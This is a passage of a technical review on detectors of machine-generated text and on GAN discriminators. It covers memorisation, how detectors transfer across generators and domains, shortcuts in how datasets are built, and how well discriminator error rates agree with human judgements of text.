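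In the main experiments, the training set was a random tenth of the pile, so guessing would find 10% of it. With one common design, DCGAN, the attack found the entire training set on both a collection of faces and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects. On the faces this took 250 passes through the training data. With another design, BEGAN, the attack found 62% of the training faces and only 19% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Memorisation depended on the design and on the length of training. A third design leaked little on CIFAR-10 for about 250 passes, but by 400 passes the attack found 80% of the training images.

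All the images in these rankings were real, so an image ranked near the top because it was in the training set. A researcher who used such a discriminator to rank Amazon reviews would have to exclude the reviews it was trained on, because those could rank highest regardless of quality.

This attack can also detect memorisation that leaves no gap in accuracy. Suppose a discriminator gives every training review 0.99, every new real review 0.95 and every generated review 0.05. It is 100% accurate on both training and held-out data, but the attack would identify every training review from its higher score. A small accuracy gap shows that memorisation isn't responsible for the discriminator's accuracy, but memorisation may still affect the scores.

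### Looking for the same thing in text

These experiments all used images. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) describes the same attack for music and warns that a discriminator may reveal its training examples even when the generator generalises well. Recent studies of text detectors mostly use "overfitting" to mean a different problem.

*Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2025) tested one detector trained only on the training portions of the datasets used for evaluation. It did best on held-out texts from those datasets and worst on two datasets from elsewhere, which the paper attributes to "over-fitting to the data distribution". This differs from memorising the examples, because the detector still did very well on new texts from the same distribution.

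A detector can fail badly on changed text even when it has no training examples to memorise. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, generated text from one language model with 37 decoding configurations. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random generated text as more machine-like than a random human one. Changing the decoding reduced it from 0.99 to 0.01 in the worst cases. Unsupervised detectors, which don't learn from labelled examples, were especially vulnerable. A detector whose memorised examples no longer helped would score near 0.5, the level of guessing. A detector that scores 0.01 ranks almost every pair in the wrong order, so it must be using a real difference between the two kinds of text but interpreting it in reverse.

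### Why was Wikipedia harder?

The best place to look for memorisation in text is an odd result from Bakhtin and colleagues, who trained discriminators on fiction (Books), news (CCNews) and Wikipedia articles (Wikitext). Each example was a 160-token passage, and in the generated examples a language model had written 20 or 40 of the tokens. The table gives held-out accuracy in percent. The passage counts are estimates based on corpus size and the spacing of the passages.

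| | Books | CCNews | Wikitext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 690 million | 21.7 billion | 113 million |
| Real training passages, approx. | 17 million | 136 million | 2.8 million |
| Linear classifier | 59.8 | 58.6 | 56.3 |
| Small recurrent network | 84.7 | 77.6 | 71.0 |
| Large recurrent network | 86.7 | 80.1 | 72.8 |
| Transformer | 91.7 | 88.4 | 76.4 |

The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, was 12 points less accurate on Wikitext than on CCNews and 15 points less accurate than on Books. *Real or Fake?* (Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, attributes this to overfitting to the smaller dataset. The 2020 version reports the same accuracies but attributes the gap to Wikitext being both smaller and more diverse.

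Diversity is an awkward explanation, because the same paragraph also uses the greater variety of style and topics in Books to explain why it is easier. Both claims could be true. Varied text is harder to generate, which helps the discriminator, but variety also leaves the discriminator with fewer examples of each kind of text. Unless both effects are measured, diversity could explain either high or low accuracy.

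Corpus size doesn't fully explain accuracy either. CCNews has 31 times as many tokens as Books, but the discriminator was less accurate on it. On Wikitext, the same transformer discriminator did much better against other generators, reaching 87.9% against a smaller transformer and 92.9% against a convolutional network, an older type. Wikitext's 113 million tokens can therefore be enough when the generated text differs more clearly from real text.

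Some evidence still suggests a shortage of data. The linear classifier, which learns one number for each token in the vocabulary and has little room to memorise passages, did only 3.5 points worse on Wikitext than on Books, while the transformer did 15.3 points worse. This is consistent with the larger network needing more examples than Wikitext could provide. But the transformer was still the best discriminator on Wikitext, so any memorising did not cancel out the benefit of its size.

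The most useful test was adding training text from other sources. Training the discriminator on Wikitext and CCNews together raised its Wikitext accuracy from 76.4% to 81.0% and hardly changed its CCNews accuracy. Adding Books instead raised Wikitext accuracy to 78.3%. So 76.4% can't have been the best possible accuracy. The real and generated text differed in ways that the discriminator had missed, and examples from outside Wikipedia helped it find them.

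This supports the explanation that the discriminator had too little data, but a discriminator with too few examples can miss a subtle pattern without memorising any passages. The result is also consistent with the diversity explanation, since news articles could supply more examples of some kinds of text that are rare in Wikitext. Even with 21.7 billion extra tokens, Wikitext accuracy remained more than 7 points below the CCNews figure.

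Some of the remaining difference could come from greater overlap between real and generated text, but that depends on the sampling method, which the two versions of the study report differently. *Real or Fake?* reports top-k sampling with k = 10, whereas the 2020 version reports ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. With top-k sampling, a single token outside the generator's ten most likely shows that a continuation is real. If one real token in ten fell outside the top ten, 98.5% of real 40-token continuations would contain at least one such token. The best possible accuracy would then be close to 100%, and nearly all of the shortfall would be due to the discriminator. With ordinary sampling, the best possible accuracy could be much lower.

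The generator may also have memorised text, since it was trained on the same passages that supplied the discriminator's real examples. If it had partly memorised Wikitext, its continuations would be unusually close to the originals for training passages but not for held-out ones. The discriminator would then be trained and tested on different kinds of generated text, and could lose accuracy without memorising anything itself. Gârbacea and colleagues avoided this by training the generators and discriminators on separate reviews.

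Training accuracy on Wikitext would help show whether the discriminator memorised its training set. A figure near 99% would mean a large gap between training and test accuracy, while one near 78% would mean that the discriminator couldn't reliably separate even the passages it had learned from. Another test would be to cut Books to 113 million tokens, retrain both networks and see how far accuracy falls from 91.7%.

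It would also help to know whether the texts the discriminator misclassified were real or generated, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. If it had memorised real passages, it should mistake new real passages for generated ones. *Real or Fake?* suggests the opposite tendency, concluding that the discriminators learned the regularities of generated text and so classified anything unlike their training generator's output as real.

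### Remedies and their limits

More data is the most direct remedy. The image models that memorised ImageNet also became unstable in training, but on a private collection of 292 million images they stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. Generated text is easy to produce, but real text from a particular source can run out. More data also doesn't remove shortcuts such as the line breaks in text from PDFs, since every extra PDF adds more of them.

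*Real or Fake?* stopped training after 2.5 million examples without improvement on the validation set, so its 76.4% on Wikitext was reached with early stopping. Early stopping prevents some memorisation, but it can't supply patterns missing from a small sample, and it doesn't keep the discriminator from learning shortcuts.

A penalty on the discriminator can also restrain it. In the ImageNet experiments, one such penalty at its usual strength stabilised training but reduced a standard score for the generated images by 45%. The discriminator's validation accuracy stayed at 50–55% under every form of restraint tested. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that defences against their attack either failed or made the generator much worse.

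Augmentation changes the examples at random so that the discriminator rarely receives the same one twice. Karras and colleagues applied up to 18 kinds of change, such as rotations and color shifts, to both real and generated images, and raised or lowered their frequency according to r_t. A survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), credits the method with preventing overfitting even on small datasets. But if every image is turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees, the discriminator can't tell which way up the originals were, and the generator starts producing sideways faces. Leaving at least a fifth of the images unturned generally prevented this. With 140,000 training images, every kind of augmentation made the results worse.

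Few changes to a text are as harmless as rotating an image. Re-wrapping lines is one, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that standardising the format before training improved results on other datasets. Swapping or replacing words is riskier because it can turn a good sentence into a bad one. If the altered sentences keep their original labels in training, the discriminator learns to ignore the kind of error that a reader would object to.

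A pretrained discriminator has already learned from a large body of text, so it needs fewer labeled examples. Bakhtin and colleagues' transformer began as a language model. A larger transformer with broader pretraining raised accuracy on CCNews from 88.5% to 94.1% when both were trained on all three corpora, but it also differed in design, so pretraining may not account for the whole gain. The researchers gave no Wikitext result for the larger network because its pretraining data had included all of Wikipedia, and therefore the held-out articles.

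## Detecting text from new generators and new domains

A held-out test can expose memorisation, but its text comes from the same generator and the same human-written collection as the training text. A discriminator that has learned how machine writing in general differs from human writing should also recognise text from an unfamiliar language model on an unfamiliar subject. If it has learned only features specific to one model or one collection, its accuracy should fall.

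Bakhtin and colleagues tested this by varying the corpus and the generator's architecture (the design of its network). Their in-domain setting keeps both the same, but the test generator is trained separately from different random starting values, so the discriminator can't succeed by learning quirks specific to one training run. The cross-architecture setting changes only the architecture, the cross-corpus setting changes only the corpus, and the "wild" setting changes both.

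Changing the corpus changes both the real and the generated text, because the real passages come from the corpus and the generator is trained on it. If a discriminator trained on novels is less accurate on Wikipedia, the drop alone doesn't show whether unfamiliar human writing or unfamiliar machine writing caused it. A change in the generator's architecture is easier to interpret because the real passages still come from the same corpus.

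### A new architecture

Bakhtin and colleagues ran the cross-architecture test on Wikitext with two generators, a convolutional network and a small transformer. The generators predicted Wikipedia text about equally well, with perplexities of 35.4 and 33.5. The table gives the discriminator's accuracy in percent.

| Trained on text from | Tested on convolutional network | Tested on small transformer |
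|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 92.9 | 81.2 |
| Small transformer | 86.5 | 87.9 |

Training a discriminator on the wrong generator lowers its score by about the same amount in either direction. When discriminators are compared on the same test, down the columns, the one trained on the other generator's text scores 6.4 points lower in one case and 6.7 in the other. The losses along the rows differ more because the two tests are not equally hard. A discriminator trained on the transformer's text loses only 1.4 points on the convolutional network's text, while one trained on the convolutional network's text loses 11.7 on the transformer's. The convolutional network's text is easier to detect, which hides part of the first loss and exaggerates the second.

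The discriminators did worse on text from a much larger generator. In *Real or Fake?*, Bakhtin and colleagues tested two discriminators trained on all three corpora on news written by a transformer with 1.4 billion parameters, seven times as many as the training generator, that had learned from the same news corpus. Their accuracies were 65.4% and 64.7%, compared with 88.5% and 94.1% on news from a generator of the original size. Perhaps the larger model wrote news that was closer to real news, or perhaps it left traces that the discriminators hadn't learned. Training a discriminator on the larger model's own output would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one. Either way, the study's description of its discriminators as remarkably robust to changes of architecture fits the small table better than this result.

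### A new corpus

Changing the corpus did more damage. All the figures below are for the same type of discriminator and generator.

| Training corpora | Books | CCNews | Wikitext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 91.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| CCNews | 60.6 | 88.4 | 65.5 |
| Wikitext | 70.9 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Books + CCNews | 90.4 | 88.5 | 68.3 |
| Books + Wikitext | 91.5 | 73.6 | 78.3 |
| CCNews + Wikitext | 73.5 | 88.3 | 81.0 |
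| All three | 90.4 | 88.5 | 80.9 |

The discriminator trained on Books was right 91.7% of the time on new passages from Books but 59.1% of the time on Wikitext, 9 points better than guessing. Most of what it had learned applied only to fiction and to a language model that writes fiction.

The discriminator trained on Wikitext had the lowest score on its own corpus, but its score fell the least on the other corpora. It lost less than 6 points on either of them, while the other two discriminators lost between 23 and 33. One possible reason is that a network trained on a small corpus learns mainly the broad features that many texts share, while one trained on a large corpus can also learn narrower features. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the table shows that held-out accuracy on the old material is a poor basis for choosing a discriminator for new material.

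The discriminator trained on all three corpora scored 80.9% on Wikitext and did similarly well on the others. Bakhtin and colleagues call it very robust to the testing conditions, but it had trained on every corpus in the test. Discriminators trained on two corpora give better evidence, because the third was left out of their training. The paper reports a large improvement from training on two corpora instead of one, which is true when the comparison is with the worse of the two single-corpus results. Compared with the better one, the gain was 2.6 points on Books, 2.8 on Wikitext and zero on CCNews.

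### Both at once

For the wild setting, Bakhtin and colleagues used GPT-2, OpenAI's family of language models trained on 8 million web pages. A published collection supplied 250,000 texts for each combination of model and sampling method, along with real web pages for comparison. They had trained the discriminator on Books, CCNews and Wikitext with the original generator. It scored each text in blocks of 160 tokens and averaged the results.

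They also fine-tuned it, which means continuing its training on new examples. They fine-tuned one version on text from the smallest GPT-2 model and another on text from the model it would be tested on.

| GPT-2 model and sampling | No fine-tuning (wild) | Fine-tuned on smallest model | Fine-tuned on same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 million, top-k | 93.25 | – | 99.09 |
| 137 million, plain | 66.04 | – | 99.80 |
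| 380 million, top-k | 88.19 | 97.37 | 98.07 |
| 380 million, plain | 55.06 | 97.35 | 99.43 |
| 762 million, top-k | 83.88 | 93.58 | 96.50 |
| 762 million, plain | 64.03 | 95.96 | 99.42 |
| 1,542 million, top-k | 79.18 | 90.17 | 95.01 |
| 1,542 million, plain | 61.29 | 91.76 | 99.00 |

Without fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 93.25% for the smallest model with top-k sampling to 55.06% for the 380-million-parameter model with plain sampling, which draws from the full vocabulary. Fine-tuning raised the lower figure to 99.43%, which means, by the identity that links accuracy to the total variation distance, that the human and GPT-2 text were almost completely separate. Accuracy was low before fine-tuning because the discriminator had learned differences that were little help in detecting this model's text, not because GPT-2 wrote like people.

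Even the high figures somewhat overstate the discriminator's ability, because GPT-2 had written these texts from beginning to end, whereas the passages in the earlier tests had only 20 or 40 generated tokens out of 160. When Bakhtin and colleagues varied the length of the real opening, accuracy was highest with no opening.

Sampling made more difference than model size. Text from plain sampling was always easier to detect than top-k text after fine-tuning on the same model's output, but always much harder without fine-tuning. A discriminator that had learned the signs of top-k sampling would behave this way, because plain sampling doesn't leave those signs. The 2019 and 2020 versions differ on how the training generator sampled, and this result supports the 2019 version.

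A far simpler classifier did better when it was trained on the kind of text it was tested on. The GPT-2 collection includes a linear classifier based on TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is elsewhere. Trained on plain samples from the 380-million-parameter model, it reached 88.94% on them, some 34 points above the unadapted transformer. Results for OpenAI's own detector show again that a high score on text from the training generator is a poor guide to performance on text from a new one. On top-k text from the largest model, OpenAI's detector scored 96.0% and Bakhtin and colleagues' discriminator 95.0% when both had trained on that model's text. When both had trained only on text from the smallest model, their scores on the same test were 79.3% and 90.2%.

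### Scrambled text looks more real

These results show where discriminators fail, but not what they rely on. To investigate that, Bakhtin and colleagues damaged real passages from the Wikitext test set by either replacing a word or swapping two neighbouring words. In an invented example, a swap would turn "the bridge opened in 1932" into "the bridge in opened 1932". They did this at positions throughout the 160-token passages, scored the damaged text with both a language model and a discriminator trained on Wikitext, and averaged the effect over the test set.

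Every kind of damage made the passages less probable under the language model, as one would hope, but made the discriminator rate them as more real. The discriminator reacted mainly to damage near the beginning or end of a passage, where the generated tokens had always been in training. The discriminators' high scores for random text fit the same pattern.

The researchers also searched for the most effective replacements using a discriminator's gradients, which show how a small change to each word would move the score. They tested this on a generated continuation of a Wikipedia article about the actor Robert Boulter. Replacing five words raised the passage's score from −0.77 to 0.00, where higher means more real. One phrase changed from "After graduating with a degree in drama" to "After Health with a degree in edited". The word "Health" alone raised the score to −0.35. The passage's perplexity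 under the language model rose from about 21 to 117.

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded from these results that their discriminators had learned the regularities of generated text, which they thought were much easier to learn than those of real text. This fits the evidence as a general tendency, but there are exceptions. The same search also found replacements that made real text look generated. In one real passage, changing "Derek Jacobi" to "connected Jacobi" and replacing four other words lowered the score from −0.25 to −0.78. The unaltered generated continuation had scored about the same, although no generator had written the altered real passage.

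The test also doesn't prove that the discriminator failed to learn the density ratio. Swapping two words makes a sentence less probable under both the human and generator distributions. If its probability falls further under the generator distribution, the ratio of human to generator probability rises, and even a perfect discriminator would score the damaged sentence higher. People occasionally put words in the wrong order, and a generator restricted to its ten most likely tokens usually can't. Whether the discriminator estimated the ratio well or was inaccurate on unfamiliar input, its score rose as the writing got worse.

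The language model had the opposite weakness. When Bakhtin and colleagues used its probabilities to separate real Wikitext passages from generated ones, they got 50.5% accuracy, no better than guessing, yet scrambling the words lowered those probabilities immediately. They didn't consider the discriminator's behaviour a serious problem for their own purpose, because in their combined model the language model's very low probability for gibberish outweighs the discriminator's high score. Someone who uses the discriminator alone to judge text doesn't have that correction.

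### Which features predict transfer?

GPT-2 is now several generations out of date. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, ran a similar experiment with seven newer language models from the Mistral, DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and Solar families. They collected 3,000 human texts in each of four domains: scientific abstracts, news, Amazon reviews and answers to questions. Each model then wrote a counterpart to every human text under each of six prompting strategies, for a total of 504,000 texts. The simplest prompt gave only basic information such as a title and a length. Others added three human examples, a human text whose style the model should copy, or a request to reason step by step. Another had the model criticise and revise its own draft.

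The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained networks, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, as detectors, which most of this literature calls discriminators. They trained a separate detector for every combination of prompt, model and domain, 168 for each network, and then changed one of the three at a time.

All of the detectors were nearly perfect on new texts of the kind they had trained on. Changing the prompt usually lowered accuracy only slightly, but accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when either the training prompts or the test prompts included three human examples. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did badly on text from Llama. Accuracy fell most when the domain changed, with detectors trained on abstracts scoring as low as 57% on news.

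To explain these losses, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features, such as sentence length, verb tenses and the frequency of individual pronouns. For each feature f, they calculated a shift:

Δf is the value of f in human text minus its value in generated text in training, minus the same difference in testing.

Suppose past-tense verbs make up 9% of the words in human training texts and 5% in generated ones, a gap of 4 points. If the gap in the test set is 1 point, the shift is 3 points, and a detector that relies on the past tense will have less to go on. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each feature's shift and the detectors' accuracy. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. These were the strongest for each kind of change:

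| What changed | DeBERTa detectors | RoBERTa detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Passive voice, 0.109 | Present tense, 0.116 |
| Language model | Past tense, 0.416 | The pronoun "it", 0.385 |
| Domain | Passive voice, 0.296 | Passive voice, 0.287 |

A correlation of 0.416 means that shifts in the past tense account for about 17% of the variation in accuracy across language models. The two networks depended on different features, although they had trained on identical texts. Xia and colleagues tested 80 features, and between 15 and 28 of them still predicted transfer between language models after the strictest correction for multiple tests. None predicted transfer between domains, where accuracy fell the most. The correlation with passive voice did not survive correction, although the paper suggests that abstracts make poor training material because they contain so many passives.

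The relationship was much stronger in some narrower cases. For reviews written by Llama, for example, the correlation between accuracy on new prompts and shifts in the number of short sentences was above 0.7. However, each of these correlations is the highest among 80 features, measured over only 36 pairs of prompts. If all 80 features were independent and irrelevant, the highest correlation would still be about 0.4 by chance. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a correlation above 0.7, but it could explain several of the paper's lower ones.

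The method could also miss features that matter. If a mismatch in either direction reduces accuracy equally, say from 95% to 75%, the losses cancel and the correlation is zero. As Xia and colleagues acknowledge, a correlation also doesn't establish a cause. Rewriting the test texts in another tense and scoring them again would test causation more directly.

### One detector, many benchmarks

*Spotlights and Blindspots* (Stowe and Patil, 2026) compares 15 publicly available detectors on seven English test sets. Some of these detectors use a language model's probabilities and don't train on labelled examples. Performance is measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fourteen of the 15 scored at least 0.82 on their best test set, but every one of them scored 0.60 or less on at least one other. A version of Fast-DetectGPT scored 1.00 on the half of a benchmark that consists of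 answers to questions, and 0.50 on the other half, which tests text reworded without changing its meaning.

They also trained detectors on 10,000 texts from each of four benchmarks. On average, a detector trained on the same benchmark as the test set had an AUROC 0.06 higher than the best detector trained on another benchmark. But on two of the seven test sets, detectors trained on other benchmarks did better. Both sets came from the MAGE benchmark but contained kinds of text that its training set did not, so training on MAGE gave no advantage.

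The errors became clearer when Stowe and Patil tested the detectors on three collections written entirely by people. This table shows the percentage of those human texts that four versions of RoBERTa labeled correctly, and the percentage of generated text that each version detected in the main tests.

| Training benchmark | Short stories | School essays | Twitter users' posts | Generated text caught |
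|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3C+ | 53 | 69 | 100 | 83 |
| M4GT | 74 | 93 | 50 | 82 |
| MAGE | 37 | 54 | 3 | 91 |
| RAID | 32 | 4 | 15 | 91 |

The RAID version classified 96% of the school essays as machine-generated. No detector in the study scored above 80% on both human and generated text.

Bakhtin and colleagues' discriminators tended to accept unfamiliar text as real, whereas these treated unfamiliar human writing as generated. Neither tendency seems to be general. A discriminator that has mainly learned the signs of generated text will treat everything else as real, and one that has mainly learned the signs of a particular kind of human text will treat everything else as generated. The balance of the classes may also have contributed, because Stowe and Patil drew their training texts at random from the benchmarks, and a training set made up mostly of generated text moves every score towards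 "generated".

Two detectors trained on the same texts can go wrong in completely different ways. For *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) collected human and generated texts in six domains: tweets, reviews, abstracts, news, student essays and creative writing. Eleven language models wrote the generated texts, usually after receiving one or more human examples to imitate. Thorat and Caines trained some detectors with the usual objective, which scores each text separately, and others with an objective that compares generated texts with human ones and concentrates on cut-offs where false alarms are rare.

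On held-out student essays from the same collection, the usual objective did slightly better. The next test used essays from other sources, including some by students at a South Korean university. At its lowest rate of false alarms, the best detector with the usual objective flagged 91.41% of the human essays and 85.72% of the generated ones. The best detector with the other objective flagged 0.66% of the human essays and 84.16% of the generated ones. The first detector therefore flagged human essays more often than generated ones, a problem that did not show up in the original held-out scores. A badly chosen cut-off alone wouldn't explain this, because it would have flagged too many essays of both kinds.

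Some measures can also hide these failures. Thorat and Caines tested nine existing detectors on their collection, and the three best had average AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96. They also used a stricter measure, which counts only cut-offs that catch at least half of the generated text with at most 5% false alarms. On this measure, the same three detectors scored between 61 and 76 out of 100, and eight of the nine scored zero on tweets.

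### Shortcuts in how datasets are made

Testing a discriminator on a new benchmark can expose a shortcut only if the new benchmark lacks it. Line breaks left over from PDF files are one shortcut that has nothing to do with writing, and the choice of topics can create another.

In Thorat and Caines' collection, a detector could identify many of the human reviews from the product category alone. The collection has human reviews from all 34 of Amazon's product categories, with 3,000 from each. To save money and time, Thorat and Caines generated reviews for only nine, including electronics, toys and gift cards. In the main part of the collection, every review from the other 25 categories is therefore human. A classifier that ignored the writing could label all reviews from those 25 categories as human and the rest as generated. It would be right about all of the generated reviews and 74% of the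 human ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87%. Books aren't among the nine categories, so it would label the review of the paperback with the cracked binding as human just because it is about a book. This doesn't prove that detectors use product category, but training a detector to reduce its errors would favour using it.

The tweets have a milder version of the same problem. They fall into three political categories, each with 5,500 generated training tweets, but the left-wing category has 25,465 human tweets and the fearmongering category has only 4,150. So 18% of the left-wing tweets are generated, compared with 57% of the fearmongering ones, and a detector can gain some accuracy just by recognising the subject.

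A discriminator can also separate the classes by language models' own tendencies. Thorat and Caines note that in the MAGE benchmark, a sentiment classifier classified about 40% of the generated Yelp reviews as positive, but 30% of the human ones. They avoided this imbalance by generating equal numbers of reviews for each star rating. They also found that language models often refused to imitate toxic tweets, so rudeness would have been good evidence of a human author if the human tweets had been left unchanged. They removed the more toxic human tweets, which eliminated that cue but also made the human sample less representative of Twitter.

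Cleaning the data is the usual remedy. Xia and colleagues deleted headings, bullet points, asterisks and opening phrases such as "Certainly!" from the generated texts. They also asked for texts about as long as the human ones, since length is an easy cue. From the human texts they removed web addresses, emojis and duplicated spaces. But cleaning can also introduce shortcuts. The paper lists standardising punctuation as a step for the human texts but not for the generated ones, so a style of quotation mark that survived only in the generated texts could reveal the source.

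A shortcut common to many datasets can look like successful transfer. If several research teams collect human text from PDFs and generated text directly from a model, a detector that relies on line breaks will work on all of their benchmarks.

### From detection to quality

Suppose a discriminator recognised text from new language models in new domains, with any prompt or sampling method, and nobody could find a shortcut in the data. This would show that it had learned something generators have in common. Language models learn from similar text by similar methods, so they can share traits that are neither good nor bad. Earlier research cited by Xia and colleagues found more passive voice in human writing than in generated writing. A detector could use this difference across dozens of models, and it would give higher scores to the passive voice wherever it occurred.

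A transfer test still labels text only by its source, real or generated. If a discriminator detects 95% of the reviews from a generator that writes better than Amazon's customers and 95% of the reviews from one that writes worse, it has transferred very well, but it gives low scores to both the best and the worst reviews.

Some of what discriminators learn agrees with readers' preferences. When Bakhtin and colleagues used bidirectional discriminators, which can use the words on both sides of any point, to choose among a language model's continuations, people preferred the chosen ones to ordinary output in 56% to 60% of comparisons. A separate discriminator, trained on text from other generators, also classified the chosen texts as human 31.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for ordinary output. But readers showed no clear preference for texts chosen by the type of discriminator that had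 reached 88.4% accuracy on news. They favoured its choices in 52.9% of comparisons with the basic language model and 50% with a larger one, which could easily be chance.

Good transfer can even make a detector's scores a worse measure of quality. Thorat and Caines describe a live experiment at the University of Reading in 2023, in which markers unknowingly graded AI-written submissions. The markers missed 94% of them and generally gave them higher grades than the students' own work. A detector that worked perfectly there would have given its lowest scores to the submissions the markers tended to prefer.

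## Ranking generators by how often they fool a discriminator

If a discriminator's mistakes are a good measure of a generator, the generator that fools it most often should also be the one whose text readers prefer. Testing this requires several generators, a discriminator's error rate on each, and readers' judgements of the same generators. Kannan and Vinyals had only one generator, the Smart Reply model, so they could not compare their discriminator's accuracy of 62.5% with a result for another generator. The discriminator's preference for longer and rarer replies was mildly encouraging, because it matched known complaints about the system. But they wrote that they lacked evidence that a model with lower discriminator accuracy would also do better in human evaluation.

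They also doubted that error rate would rank generators correctly. Sampled replies were harder for discriminators to detect than replies chosen by beam search, so the ranking would favour sampling, even though people had found that some search usually helps to produce the best replies. Kannan and Vinyals still thought the idea worth pursuing, and suggested that each research group contribute a discriminator so that any new system could be tested against several.

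*Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (Bruni and Fernández, 2017) compared a discriminator with human judges on real and fake dialogue excerpts. According to Gârbacea and colleagues, the discriminator did about as well as the human judges, who often disagreed about which passages were coherent. Two judges can be equally accurate and still judge individual excerpts differently. If each is right on 70% of the excerpts and they never make a mistake on the same one, they agree on only 40% of the excerpts.

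### Twelve review generators

Gârbacea and colleagues made the full comparison with their 12 generators of Amazon reviews and seven discriminators trained on the pooled output. For the human ranking, they took 150 reviews from each generator and added 1,800 real ones. Each of the 900 annotators labeled ten real and ten generated reviews as real or fake, and five people labeled each review. In the human ranking and in each discriminator's ranking, a generator ranked high if few of its reviews were labeled fake.

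Five of the seven discriminators detected generated text more accurately than the majority vote of five human annotators, which was right 72.6% of the time. Individual annotators were right 66.6% of the time. The best discriminator, a recurrent network, reached 77.6% on the full test set. But none of the seven discriminators' rankings of the generators correlated positively with people's rankings.

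The study measured this with Kendall's tau, among other statistics. Twelve generators form 66 pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that two judges order the same way, minus the number they order in opposite ways, divided by 66. Tau between the recurrent network and the individual human votes was −0.55, which means they ordered 15 pairs the same way and 51 in opposite ways. The seven discriminators ranged from −0.45 to −0.64 against individual votes, and from −0.55 to −0.73 against majority votes. Ordering each pair at random would have agreed with people more often. Pooling the generators doesn't seem to be the cause, because separate discriminators, one per generator, also had a tau of −0.45 with the individual votes.

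The table shows the percentage of reviews that two of the discriminators identified as generated, for seven of the generators. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences a generator's reviews share with one another, so a higher figure means less variety.

| Generator | Caught by recurrent network | Caught by simple classifier (SVM) | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, temperature 1.0 | 48.3 | 50.3 | 0.19 |
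| Same model, temperature 0.7 | 92.6 | 78.7 | 0.48 |
| Same model, temperature 0.5 | 99.3 | 94.7 | 0.70 |
| Contexts to Sequences | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.90 |
| Gated Contexts to Sequences | 98.4 | 96.3 | 0.73 |
| MLE SeqGAN | 41.5 | 52.4 | 0.12 |
| Google's news model | 84.6 | 78.6 | 0.17 |

The first three rows come from one language model. It was one of the hardest generators to detect at temperature 1.0 and one of the easiest at 0.5.

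Gated Contexts to Sequences, which writes a review from details such as the product, fooled people most often, but the recurrent network detected 98.4% of its reviews. MLE SeqGAN, one of four generators from the adversarial family, fooled that network most often, but people tended to recognise its reviews as fake. Differences in variety explain much of this reversal. The less varied generator in a pair fooled people more often in 62 of the 66 pairs, but the recurrent network detected it more easily in 55 of them.

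One review from Contexts to Sequences includes the words "i love the characters and the story line". A shopper who read it alone would have little reason to suspect a machine wrote it, but the discriminators had trained on 22,750 reviews from that generator and could learn how often it repeats itself. One of MLE SeqGAN's reviews contains the phrase "in college kids has been lost", which a reader would notice immediately, yet the recurrent network classified 58.5% of that generator's reviews as real.

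The discriminators also failed the study's sanity check. All seven ranked Google's news model above at least three of the generators trained on reviews, including the one people liked best. This is partly because the training data contained only about a fifth as many reviews from Google's model as from each of the other generators.

BLEU, a much cruder measure, ranked 58 of the 66 pairs the same way as the individual human votes. It counts the word sequences that a text shares with reference texts, which here were the ten most similar real reviews. But BLEU's ranking also matched a ranking by lack of variety on 62 pairs. A bland review shares phrases with many real ones and with its own generator's other reviews. In this experiment, BLEU may have matched the human votes mainly because neither BLEU nor the voters penalized bland text much.

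### What the annotators judged

The annotators judged whether each review was real, not whether it was good. The negative correlations therefore compare two ways of judging realism and don't show that discriminators prefer bad reviews. A generated review that recommends a book "to anyone who likes a good read" is convincing because Amazon has plenty of reviews like it, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a book. Constant repetition is a real fault in a review generator, and the discriminators could detect it, while an annotator with 20 mixed reviews could not.

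Agreement among the annotators was also poor, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. From the study's figures, two people who judged the same review gave the same answer about 66% of the time, compared with 53% by chance. However, each generator's human score rests on 750 votes, so much of the random disagreement averages out. Random noise would also move a correlation towards zero and couldn't easily produce −0.7. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the annotators share, such as trusting anything that sounds like a typical review.

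### Replacing the true labels with human votes

Gârbacea and colleagues then tested the discriminators, without retraining them, on the 3,600 annotated reviews, using the annotators' majority vote as the correct answer instead of each review's true source. The correlations with the human ranking became positive, though still weaker than BLEU's. They explain that imperfect labels had biased the discriminators, because bots may have written some of the Amazon reviews.

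At least part of the change has a simpler explanation. Suppose a useless discriminator calls every review generated. Its accuracy is 100% on every generator when scored against the true labels, so it can't rank them. If it is scored against the human votes instead, its accuracy on each generator equals the share of that generator's reviews that most people called fake. The majority-vote ranking uses the same share, so the useless discriminator would match it perfectly.

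The recurrent network labeled every review as generated on Contexts to Sequences. Each of those reviews that fooled most people now counts as a mistake by the discriminator, which improves the generator's grade. Some of the positive correlation therefore comes from using the human votes on both sides of the comparison.

The original ranking used only generated reviews, whose source is certain, so bots on Amazon also can't have affected its labels. Bot-written reviews could have distorted the discriminators during training, but the study did not retrain them on cleaner labels, which would be needed to test this.

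### Decoding that fools people

The review generators differed in many ways besides variety. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) used a single language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and changed only the decoding. It compared plain sampling with top-k sampling, which draws from the 40 most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling, which draws from the most likely tokens that together make up 96% of the probability.

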